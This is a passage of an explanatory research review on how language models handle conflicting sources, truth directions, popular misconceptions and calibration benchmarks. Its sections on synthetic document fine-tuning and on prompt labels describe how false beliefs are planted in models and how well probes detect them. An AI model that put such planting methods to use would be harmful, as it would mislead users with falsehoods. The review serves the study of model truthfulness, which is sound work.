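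The order of the parts mattered in other ways. If the name came before the alias, the model did very poorly on questions asking for the name and showed no gap on them. This matches the "reversal curse", a known weakness in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". If the tag came last, the gap disappeared for questions asking for the name and was weaker for the others. Li and colleagues likewise found no separation between their two groups of sources inside the model when newspaper names came at the end of a biography.

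### Planting a claim with synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes many documents that treat a chosen claim as true and another model trains on them. They started from a detailed description of a world where the claim holds, including background and consequences. From this they generated about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Meta's assistant model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the text.

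They did this separately for 24 false claims of four kinds. Some are about events after the model's original training data ends, so no earlier text contradicts them. Others, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022, are about earlier events and contradict particular reports. A third group contains subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air. Claims in the last group, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge.

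A model can repeat a sentence without using it elsewhere, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, which is how far a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They test this in three ways.

The first test is whether a planted claim affects the model's answers on related tasks. One planted claim is that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model for the code of a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one.

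The second test is whether the model keeps asserting the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The third test examines the model's internals with probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones.

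On most claims, the fine-tuned model passed the behavioural tests, using the claims in indirect tasks and usually defending them. The probes classified the planted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, trained to find planted falsehoods, detected most of them but failed to detect any of the claims about later events and three of five about earlier ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

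Models held planted claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted fairly well how successfully the claim could be planted (r² near 0.6 on most measures). Earlier learning therefore still counts against new documents that contradict it, much as a prior probability should, but a few thousand false documents can be enough to plant a plausible claim.

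### Famous names, invented names and no names

Slocum and colleagues, who knew of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work, tested whether the apparent credibility of the documents mattered. They began with documents that were vague, sometimes inconsistent with the intended claim, and visibly artificial, with unfilled placeholders for names. They then had a language model revise them with different aims. Removing inconsistencies and stating the claim more directly each improved uptake substantially. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

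They then made four versions of their finished documents. The first replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. The second used believable but fictional names, and the third had no affiliations or other marks of credibility. These three versions made no difference to how far the model adopted the claims.

The fourth version, which replaced technical language with lay language, did lower uptake on some tests, most clearly on Context Comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which uses the same test, describes it as showing the model a true and a false account and asking it to reason about which is more likely. Those accounts are highly technical, so training on technical documents may have prepared the model better for them. The lay versions were also more generic than the originals, and Slocum and colleagues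 say the cause of the drop is hard to determine. The drop might reflect a weak form of the preference for formal writing that Li and colleagues found, but it is poor evidence that the model judges expertise.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, increasing the number of document types hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its performance on indirect tasks. With the fewest types, the documents were only paraphrases of one description. Like the eighty copied posts, documents that all derive from one description add no independent evidence, but greater variety among them made it easier for the model to apply the claim in new situations.

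### Taught records and asserted reputations

The two experiments manipulate different things, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each tag a track record by pairing it with a thousand people about whom it was consistently right or consistently wrong. Slocum and colleagues only inserted the names of sources. A famous university's name may have appeared often in a model's original training, but rarely in text that shows how often statements attributed to the university agree with other texts.

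They also compared good reputations only with unknown ones, never attributing the claims to people or institutions known for being wrong. In an unexplained result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a tag with no record did better than a reliable one on the name test. This suggests that a bad record may reduce learning more than a good record increases it. If so, replacing famous institutions with fictional ones should change little, which would reconcile the findings. But this explanation rests on one anomaly that disappeared when the researchers trained on everything at once.

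The absence of opposing documents may also matter. In the credibility experiment, all 40,000 documents supported the claim, so they could conflict only with what the model had originally learned. The vague early documents show that inconsistency within the corpus weakens uptake, but those inconsistencies did not come from identifiable rival sources. Krestnikov mixed contradictory answers but did not label their sources. A direct test would be to teach a model the records of several named institutions, then divide supporting and contradicting documents between them.

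Another possibility is that tens of thousands of documents already produce nearly full adoption, which leaves credibility almost no room to increase it. This probably explains some of the result on plausible claims, where answers to open questions were already close to their highest level with fewer documents. It does not explain everything, because Context Comparison scores kept improving as documents were added and also shifted with the change to lay language.

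Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, give some support to the idea that a model's reliance on a source depends on the track record it was taught. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 different claims, nearly all of them false. They put a label containing the claim before each document, and the document always treated the claim as true. They then put a new false claim inside the label, asked questions about it, and counted the responses that acted on the claim without citing the label as its source.

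On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Training had this effect even though most of the labeled statements were false, because the document that followed the label always agreed with it. Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal state. The signal was near zero when a false statement was inside the label, and higher when the same statement was in the prompt without the label.

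The figures overstate the change in what the model accepts. The original model often accepted the claim too, but it nearly always mentioned the source, and that mention counted as a failure. The new test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on two public sets of false claims. When users pushed back, the model gave up claims from the label more readily than a model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one claim. The label takes effect while the model is answering, so the experiment does not show that a taught record makes a model learn more from new training text.

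Their comparison models that were fine-tuned on documents about a single false claim lost much of their ability to distinguish real entities from invented ones, while the label-trained model kept most of it. If planting a falsehood generally weakens this ability, models may become less able to distinguish famous institutions from fictional ones during the same training.

### Source labels in pretraining

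Developers can also supply information about sources from the start. Gao and colleagues put web domains before documents and tested whether the domain names themselves matter. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on ten standard tests.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Web domain | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
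| Address ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain replaced by a random string | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

A model trained without labels reached 56.7 only after 240 billion tokens. The one-point gain is modest and comes from single training runs, though similar gains appeared with other text collections and model sizes.

Random strings worked as well as real domains as labels, so the model did not need to recognise a name like Wikipedia's. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help by grouping documents. The model could still have learned how reliable each source was, because a model can learn this for an arbitrary string, as it did for Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags. Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or that it may organise its knowledge better without estimating their quality.

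The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with domain labels, but training longer without labels and selecting better documents each raised it to 37.8. The labelled model's lead of 0.7 points is too small to attribute to source information.

Quality labels are a more direct test. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, neither broad labels for topic and format nor scores for educational quality brought much benefit. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), finer scales did help. With detailed labels for topic and format, a model trained on 80 billion tokens outperformed one trained in the ordinary way on 100 billion. Detailed quality scores also sped up training, but combining them with web addresses brought no further gain. An address and a quality score carry different information, so the combination might have helped more if the model were using the scores to decide which sources to rely on. The lack of further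 gain fits the grouping explanation better, though it doesn't settle the matter.

A controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), comes closer to showing that a label changes what a model retains. As Gao and colleagues describe it, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and unrelated text, and the models memorised the biographies better when a special token preceded them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the models recognise a high-quality source. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" in this experiment depends on how often documents about a person appear, and that the experiment did not test whether those documents agree with others. The same token could help a model memorise false biographies equally well if they appeared as often.

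## True and false statements that occur together

Most documents carry no label for the quality of their source, but their other claims can indicate it. A reader who finds several known errors in an article will doubt the rest of it, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training can teach a model something similar. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that represents "the moon landing was a hoax" as false could then predict the next sentence better, because such a text is more likely than most to also contain the claim that the Earth is flat.

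The hypothesis is meant to explain an earlier finding that, in many models, a linear probe can separate true from false statements on a wide range of subjects. The probe uses a single weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal vector, and the weights define a "truth direction". Ravfogel and colleagues ask why a model would develop this direction from training data without truth labels.

### Evidence from annotated articles

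*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels whether each event mentioned in a set of articles happened. Ravfogel and colleagues used these labels to test whether false events, those that did not happen, cluster in the same articles. They kept the 71,274 event mentions, from 2,913 articles, whose labels were marked as certain. Of these, 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. The share of false events also varied 23% more between articles than chance would produce.

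The clustering of false events within articles is statistically clear but weak. If one event is false, the probability that another event in the same article is also false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. Knowing whether one earlier event is true would reduce a model's uncertainty about whether the next is true by only about 0.0003 bits.

A more serious problem is that "false" here describes events rather than claims. The annotators used no outside knowledge, so they labeled an event certainly false when the text itself reports that it didn't happen. In one of the dataset's examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The stopping counts as a false event, even though the sentence may be true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected the documents for *MAVEN* from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts, although Ravfogel and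 colleagues describe the documents as news articles. The figures therefore show that reports of things that didn't happen cluster in some encyclopedia articles. They provide almost no evidence about whether false claims cluster. That remains plausible for conspiracy sites, but testing it would require different data.

### What a model gains by inferring truthfulness

Ravfogel and colleagues studied the idea in isolation by generating texts of four tokens, made up of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute, such as "Paris" for "the capital of France". With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from all A attributes. The texts have no style, so their content is a model's only evidence of whether they are true.

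Suppose that a model has memorised every correct attribute and now has to predict the second one. If it ignores the first pair, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each wrong one β = (1 − ρ)/A. These are the frequencies over all texts, and the average loss is their entropy:

L(ignoring) = −α log α − (A − 1) β log β.

If the model knows which kind of text it is reading, its loss is zero in truthful texts and log A in random ones, so on average

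L(knowing) = (1 − ρ) log A.

As A grows, α approaches ρ, and the second term of L(ignoring) approaches −(1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A. The log A terms cancel in the difference, which leaves

L(ignoring) − L(knowing) → −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The gain is the binary entropy of ρ, which is the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. It is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. Inferring truthfulness therefore helps most when truthful and random texts are equally common, and very little when nearly all texts are truthful.

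Using the first pair improves resolution. When ρ = 0.8 and there are very many attributes, a model that ignores the first pair always gives the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8, and that attribute follows 80% of the time. A model that uses the first pair gives it a probability of 1 in truthful texts and almost 0 in random ones. Both models are perfectly calibrated to the text, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0, respectively. The training loss therefore rewards a model for estimating how truthful a text is, at least where this helps to predict the text's later statements.

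### How a mismatch flattens the next prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a transformer with a single attention layer that averages the contributions of the tokens so far. In their model, a text might begin with "the capital of France", followed by either "Paris" or "Rome". After training, the subject adds a component for the memorised attribute, "Paris", to the internal vector, and the attribute in the text subtracts a component for itself. These contributions largely cancel if the text contains "Paris", but both remain if it contains "Rome", so the vector is longer. Components for the subjects cancel or remain in the same way.

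The second subject, say Churchill's nationality, then adds a component for "British", and normalisation rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair, the vector contains little else, so the component for "British" stays large and the model predicts it confidently. After a false pair, leftover components take up part of the fixed length, which shrinks the component for "British" and spreads the probabilities over many attributes. In the idealised version of the model, "Paris" gets exactly the same score as "British", because the model recalled "Paris" for the first subject and nothing cancelled it.

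Normalisation also creates the truth direction in this model. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without it, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones at the first attribute. The vectors would differ in length, but a linear probe measures position along a direction, so it cannot detect length alone.

### Memorisation first, truthfulness later

Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of such a model with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, and it learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability close to 1, even after a false pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false texts.

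Between these points, the model already has enough information to recognise a false text but doesn't use it. A calibration test over all texts would barely detect this, because 99% of them are truthful. In the remaining 1%, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to an attribute that appears only once in 512 cases.

The truth direction took longer to appear as ρ rose. It still emerged at ρ = 0.999, but not when every text was true, except in the simplified model with fixed attention. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order of events when they trained small transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Each model was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so it is unclear whether a false statement about someone's employer would have made a model less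 confident in a claim about someone's language.

### False sentences before a question

If the hypothesis is correct, large pretrained models should assign a lower probability to a correct answer when it follows false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact statements about the languages people speak. The correct language was on average 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 0.90 to about 0.20.

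A linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The researchers also directly changed the model's internal state at layer 11 by adding three times the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, including after false sentences.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The test used only one kind of fact, so the model may have continued a local pattern of naming the wrong language without estimating how truthful the text was in general. A control with false sentences on unrelated subjects would help distinguish these explanations. Ravfogel and colleagues present their toy model as a proof of concept and think real models are unlikely to use the same mechanism.

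### Clusters of truthful writers

Joshi and colleagues proposed an earlier form of the idea, the persona hypothesis that a model groups writers by features that truthful texts share, such as formality or agreement with certain facts. They tested it by training small transformers on equations from artificial "agents", with each agent's name placed before its equations. Each arithmetic operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, an agent may write the result for 3 and 2 as 5 or as 1.

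In one corpus, some agents nearly always used the operators' true meanings and others nearly always used false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators, with little overlap. Joshi and colleagues then tested the model on an operator it had never seen these agents use. After training on the first corpus, the model gave true answers for the truthful agent and false answers for the untruthful one. After training on the second, its answers showed no clear pattern, and it mostly gave false answers for the most truthful agent because the most similar agent was wrong about that operator.

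Probes recovered the true answer from inside the model in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%, whichever agent's name came first. For answers to an unrelated operation, the rates were at most 48% and 25%. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then selects one based on the agent. If large models work this way, the true answer may be available even when the context leads the model to output the false one.

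Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a real model, the assistant Alpaca, is more mixed. A probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA raised its share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. This looks more like a shift towards a truthful kind of writer than like new knowledge. But Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in this test, and a model can learn to give that answer out of habit. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each figure.

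Joshi and colleagues' agents have names, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues' model has to assess a text by comparing its claims with what it has memorised. Both the names and the comparison affect the probability, in the sum over kinds of source, that a particular kind of source is writing.

### One claim, several probabilities

In the toy data with ρ = 0.8 and 512 attributes, the best possible predictor gives a correct attribute a probability of 0.80 in the first pair. In the second pair, it gives 0.9995 if the first pair was true and 0.002 if it was false. These probabilities are calibrated to the text, but none of them is the model's probability that the fact is true. Such a model has no single probability for a claim, because the probability it assigns depends on the kind of text the context suggests.

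A model that has learned which claims occur together can give a disputed claim a higher probability when the text shows signs of an unreliable source. Suppose that a text opens with several familiar conspiracy theories and then turns to a food additive. A careful reader would give less weight to the writer's next claim. The model would give "the additive is harmful" a higher probability, because it predicts the writer's words and this kind of writer is likely to say so.

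The internal truth signal can also change with the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's assistant model Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no answers to general questions. Some questions followed an instruction to give the opposite of the real answer, so that the direction wouldn't just track what the model was about to say. The researchers then put existing conversations in the model's context, including one about machine consciousness and another in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god.

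The direction still separated true answers from false ones on general questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. After the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about their own consciousness, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. They changed much less after science-fiction stories. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

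Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a more stable signal. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, such as Darwin, and probed false statements that the figure would have believed, for example that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Prompting made the model answer in character but changed the signal little. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the false statements' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A more extensive method of character training raised them by 0.12.

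The role still had some influence. For all 15 characters (ten historical figures and five generic types from past eras), prompting lowered the scores of false claims, but less so for claims the character would have believed than for equally false claims the character would have rejected. Lampinen and colleagues probed answers in the model's turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn. This difference probably doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

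### Several signals of truth and uncertainty

Real models seem to have several truth directions, whereas one is enough in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, where each text is either truthful or random. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's next answer would be correct, using 16 question sets in areas such as trivia, science, mathematics and programming. The probes beat chance on most sets, even in models that had only been pretrained.

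However, the directions for different question sets were nearly at right angles, and a probe trained on one set often did little better than chance on another. Probes transferred better among the mathematics sets and among the factual-recall sets. They did not transfer much better in larger models. Averaged over the 16 sets, with the best layer for each, accuracy was 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69 for Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters.

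Cohen and colleagues report that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, strengthens these signals. It raised the average from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 0.72 for Qwen3-14B, so the benefit doesn't appear to be general.

This makes it risky to fit a probe on trivia and rely on it for disputed questions in medicine or history. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. In its experiments, probes transferred poorly between some pairs of domains, but a probe trained on all the domains together performed well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them considerably. The co-occurrence hypothesis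 would lead us to expect a general direction, but it doesn't explain the specialised ones.

### Truth or majority

In the toy data, the "true" attribute of a subject is defined as the one that appears with it most often in training. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe pretrained models' simple notion of truth as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". An internal signal for this kind of truth would track agreement with the majority of training examples.

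Suppose most texts in a corpus named Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model like the one in the toy experiment would memorise "Sydney". When an accurate text said "Canberra", the mismatch would make the model less confident that the text's next claim will be correct. The model would treat a text that repeated the popular error as truthful.

Real training data could correct this in part. Texts that reject a popular error are often accurate about other things, so a model could lower its loss by learning to treat such a correction differently from an ordinary mistake. The toy data cannot show whether this happens, because their errors are random and no wrong attribute becomes popular. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that false versions of real facts follow much more specific patterns.

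High accuracy also doesn't show whether a probe detects the true answer or the most common one. For facts such as birthplaces and capital cities, these are usually the same, so a probe for either would score well. Tests with planted false claims are more informative. Slocum and colleagues found that standard truth probes classified such claims as true after a model was trained on synthetic documents asserting them, and they found a similar shift when the claim came from a prompt. The probe signal can evidently depend on the claims a model has been given. However, the false claims were also the most recent information the model had received, so these experiments don't show whether a majority in the original training data has the same effect. If it does, converting the signal into a probability would bring back much of the problem with frequency matching, and a widely repeated falsehood would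 score close to a well-established fact.

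## Popular misconceptions, fact-checked claims and climate findings

In most experiments so far, the researchers wrote the conflicting texts themselves, so they knew how many supported each claim. Nobody controls these numbers for real claims, and the claims with the best evidence are usually repeated most often. If a model gives "the Earth is round" a probability near 1, that could reflect how often the claim appears in the training texts or how strong the evidence for it is. To tell these apart, researchers need claims that are popular but have weak evidence, such as common misconceptions, or claims that have strong evidence but are rarely stated.

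### TruthfulQA and the errors people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely in the training text. The questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people answer them wrongly because of a misconception. OpenAI's base model GPT-3, for example, answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. Such errors resemble Krestnikov's coherent errors, because the people who are wrong tend to give the same answer.

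The researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" is truthful. The researchers judged separately whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of the questions truthfully. The best model answered 58% truthfully when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers.

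With the standard prompt, larger models were less truthful.

| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Lin and colleagues expected this trend because a larger model fits its training text more closely. It should therefore make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat popular errors more often.

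The last column complicates this explanation. The larger models made more false claims mainly because more of their answers addressed the question. Truthful but uninformative answers fell from 22.8% for the smallest model to 2.2% for the largest, which accounts for the whole decline in truthfulness. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

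A multiple-choice version gives better evidence of a preference for the popular error. Its score is the total probability of the true reference answers divided by the total for all reference answers, true and false. This score is similar to Krestnikov's aggregate share, except that the list of false answers is incomplete. Larger models scored lower on this version too, and none did significantly better than random guessing.

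Some of the decline comes from how the researchers chose the questions. On the 380 untested questions, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 at 350 million parameters to 0.26 at 6.7 billion, then rose slightly to 0.28 at 175 billion. So the final drop in the full results probably occurred because the researchers removed questions that the largest model got right.

Three checks suggest that odd phrasing does not fully explain the remaining errors. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo/J models, which they had not used to select the questions, also became less truthful with size.

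The researchers didn't count how many training texts assert each misconception. This matters for questions like "Who really caused 9/11?", which GPT-3 answered by blaming the US government. Most texts about the attacks probably attribute them to al-Qaeda, but texts containing the question of who "really" caused them are more likely to come from conspiracy sites. So the claim that the US government was responsible could be rare in the corpus and still be the most frequent continuation in that context.

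The prompt also had a large effect. The largest GPT-3 was truthful on 12.5% of questions with a prompt that discouraged truthfulness and 58.1% with the prompt that encouraged it. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose much less, from 10.9% to 21.4%.

Later models reversed the trend with size. Lin and colleagues report tests that others ran on four systems: Gopher, whose training text was more heavily filtered for quality; InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences; WebGPT, which could search the web; and an Anthropic model trained to behave as if its prompt always included a request for honesty. All did better than the original GPT-3. On the multiple-choice version, scores rose with size again among the largest models in three of these families, but very slowly. An InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, based on a straight-line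 extrapolation.

These results show that a larger model need not repeat more misconceptions, but they do not show why. Better sources, human feedback and web access could each help without making the model weigh conflicting evidence in its training text. Newer scores are also harder to interpret. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so later training corpora may well include them. Joshi and colleagues also noted that a model can gain points by answering "no" more often. Lin and colleagues warned that putting examples from the test in the prompt would probably overstate truthfulness. This is another reason to be cautious about the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found on this test.

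### Counting documents and names

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tested whether how often words occur together in the training data affects a model's factual predictions. They used a causal framework to estimate the effect from existing data, without retraining the models. They found that these counts influence the predictions, and concluded that models rely on shallow heuristics.

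*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, across several question sets, corpora and model sizes up to 176 billion parameters. The researchers report both correlational and causal evidence for this relationship. They estimate that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to be competitive on questions with few relevant documents.

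Both results show that a model can give a well-supported fact a low probability just because the fact is rare in its training data. They don't show that a model's probabilities depend on how often a claim is asserted rather than on the evidence for it. A document that mentions both a food additive and cancer may claim a link, deny it or discuss something else. For an undisputed fact, more documents would also improve the accuracy of a model whose probabilities depended on evidence.

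A more revealing comparison uses two statements that must be either both true or both false. If Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul, then Raul has a brother named Diego, so evidence for either statement supports the other equally. He, He and colleagues (*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, 2025) tested such pairs on OLMo2-32B, an assistant whose developers publish its training data. They counted how often each name appears in Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus used for the OLMo models, and then asked the assistant about marriages, siblings, twinned towns and shared borders.

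The effect is clearest for marriages. In the first three rows, one spouse's name appears at least 100,000 times in the corpus and the other's appears less often.

| Occurrences of the rarer name | Confirmed with the frequent name first | Confirmed with the rarer name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Both names above 100,000 | 66.6% | 67.3% |

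The gap shrinks as the rarer name becomes more common and disappears when both names are frequent. It is smaller for siblings, and for shared borders there was no significant difference at the lowest frequencies. He and colleagues suggest that texts usually make the better-known entity the subject of a sentence, so the model is trained on the fact more often in that order. They found similar patterns in Llama and Qwen models.

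These comparisons include only true statements, so the model may just be more likely to answer "yes" when a sentence starts with a familiar name. Including false marriages would have tested this. The researchers also counted a fact as recognised if the model confirmed it under any of up to 36 combinations of alternative names, which makes a "yes" more likely. Still, a model that based its answers only on the evidence would give the same answer for both orders.

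Popular misconceptions require counting texts that support a claim separately from those that reject it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) sets out a method for doing this with disputed medical claims. The researchers find all documents containing a claim's two keywords. They then select up to 100 in which the keywords appear within 200 characters of each other, and use OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. From these labels they estimate the number of supporting documents in the whole corpus.

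Suppose 20,000 documents contain both keywords, and 1,000 of them have to be scanned to find 100 in which the keywords are close together. If 40 of those 100 support the claim, then an estimated 20,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 800 documents support it overall. If another 10 of the 100 oppose it, 80% of the documents that take a side support the claim, and a frequency-matching model would reproduce that share in a neutral context.

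The same study sorts models' answers about these claims into denials, neutral responses and endorsements. Comparing these answers with document counts is more informative than a TruthfulQA score, because it can show whether a model endorses the more popular unsupported claims more often. However, the three categories are a coarse substitute for a probability. Also, most of the models tested are assistants, whose developers may have trained them to reject medical misinformation no matter how often it appears in the corpus.

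### Claims that fact-checkers have judged

Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a matter is uncertain or controversial. Their test, FactCheckQA, uses claims and verdicts from fact-checking articles. It is closer to the problem of conflicting sources than a trivia test is, because people usually write such articles about claims that someone has made in public and someone else doubts.

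Researchers at Google tested several sizes of PaLM-2, the company's language model at the time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims, so a model that calls every claim false scores 50%. PaLM-2's score rose from near chance in small versions to as much as 80% in large ones.

This is the opposite of the early TruthfulQA trend, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Lin and colleagues chose questions that the largest GPT-3 tended to get wrong, which pushes its score down. PaLM-2 may also have been trained on the fact-checks, which contain the correct answers. A larger model could memorise more of these verdicts, which would raise its score even if it couldn't judge a new claim.

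A model that matches the frequencies in its training data could still agree with fact-checkers against a popular rumour. Suppose a thousand posts repeat a rumour and three fact-checks reject it. A model that matched the overall share would give the rumour a probability of about 0.997. But a prompt that asks whether a claim is true resembles a fact-check more than a post. If fact-checkers wrote almost all the training texts that contain such questions, a model that matched frequencies in that context would correctly give the rumour a low probability, without weighing the posts against the fact-checks.

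The wording of the test therefore matters a good deal. Bashlovkina and colleagues analyse how to extract a verdict from the model's response, what context to supply with the claim, and how the prompt's wording can bias the result. The 80% figure comes from one model family tested under one protocol. It measures agreement with a verdict of true or false and does not show whether the model is more confident where the evidence is stronger.

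### Recovering climate experts' confidence

In its reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rates its confidence in many findings as low, medium, high or very high. These ratings are based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree, so they reflect the weight of the evidence more closely than any true-or-false answer key.

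Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 such statements from the three most recent main reports. They removed the grades from 300 of them and asked models to supply the missing grade. The test set has 50 low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high statements, so a model that always answers "high" scores 33.3%. A model that picks among the four grades at random scores 25% on average.

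Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The main results from both years follow.

| Method | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| Always answering "high" | 33.3% |
| Three non-expert volunteers | 36.2% |
| GPT-3.5, in the 2025 paper | 39.7% |
| Keyword script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 with four worked examples, 2023 | 47.0% |
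| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on the other statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

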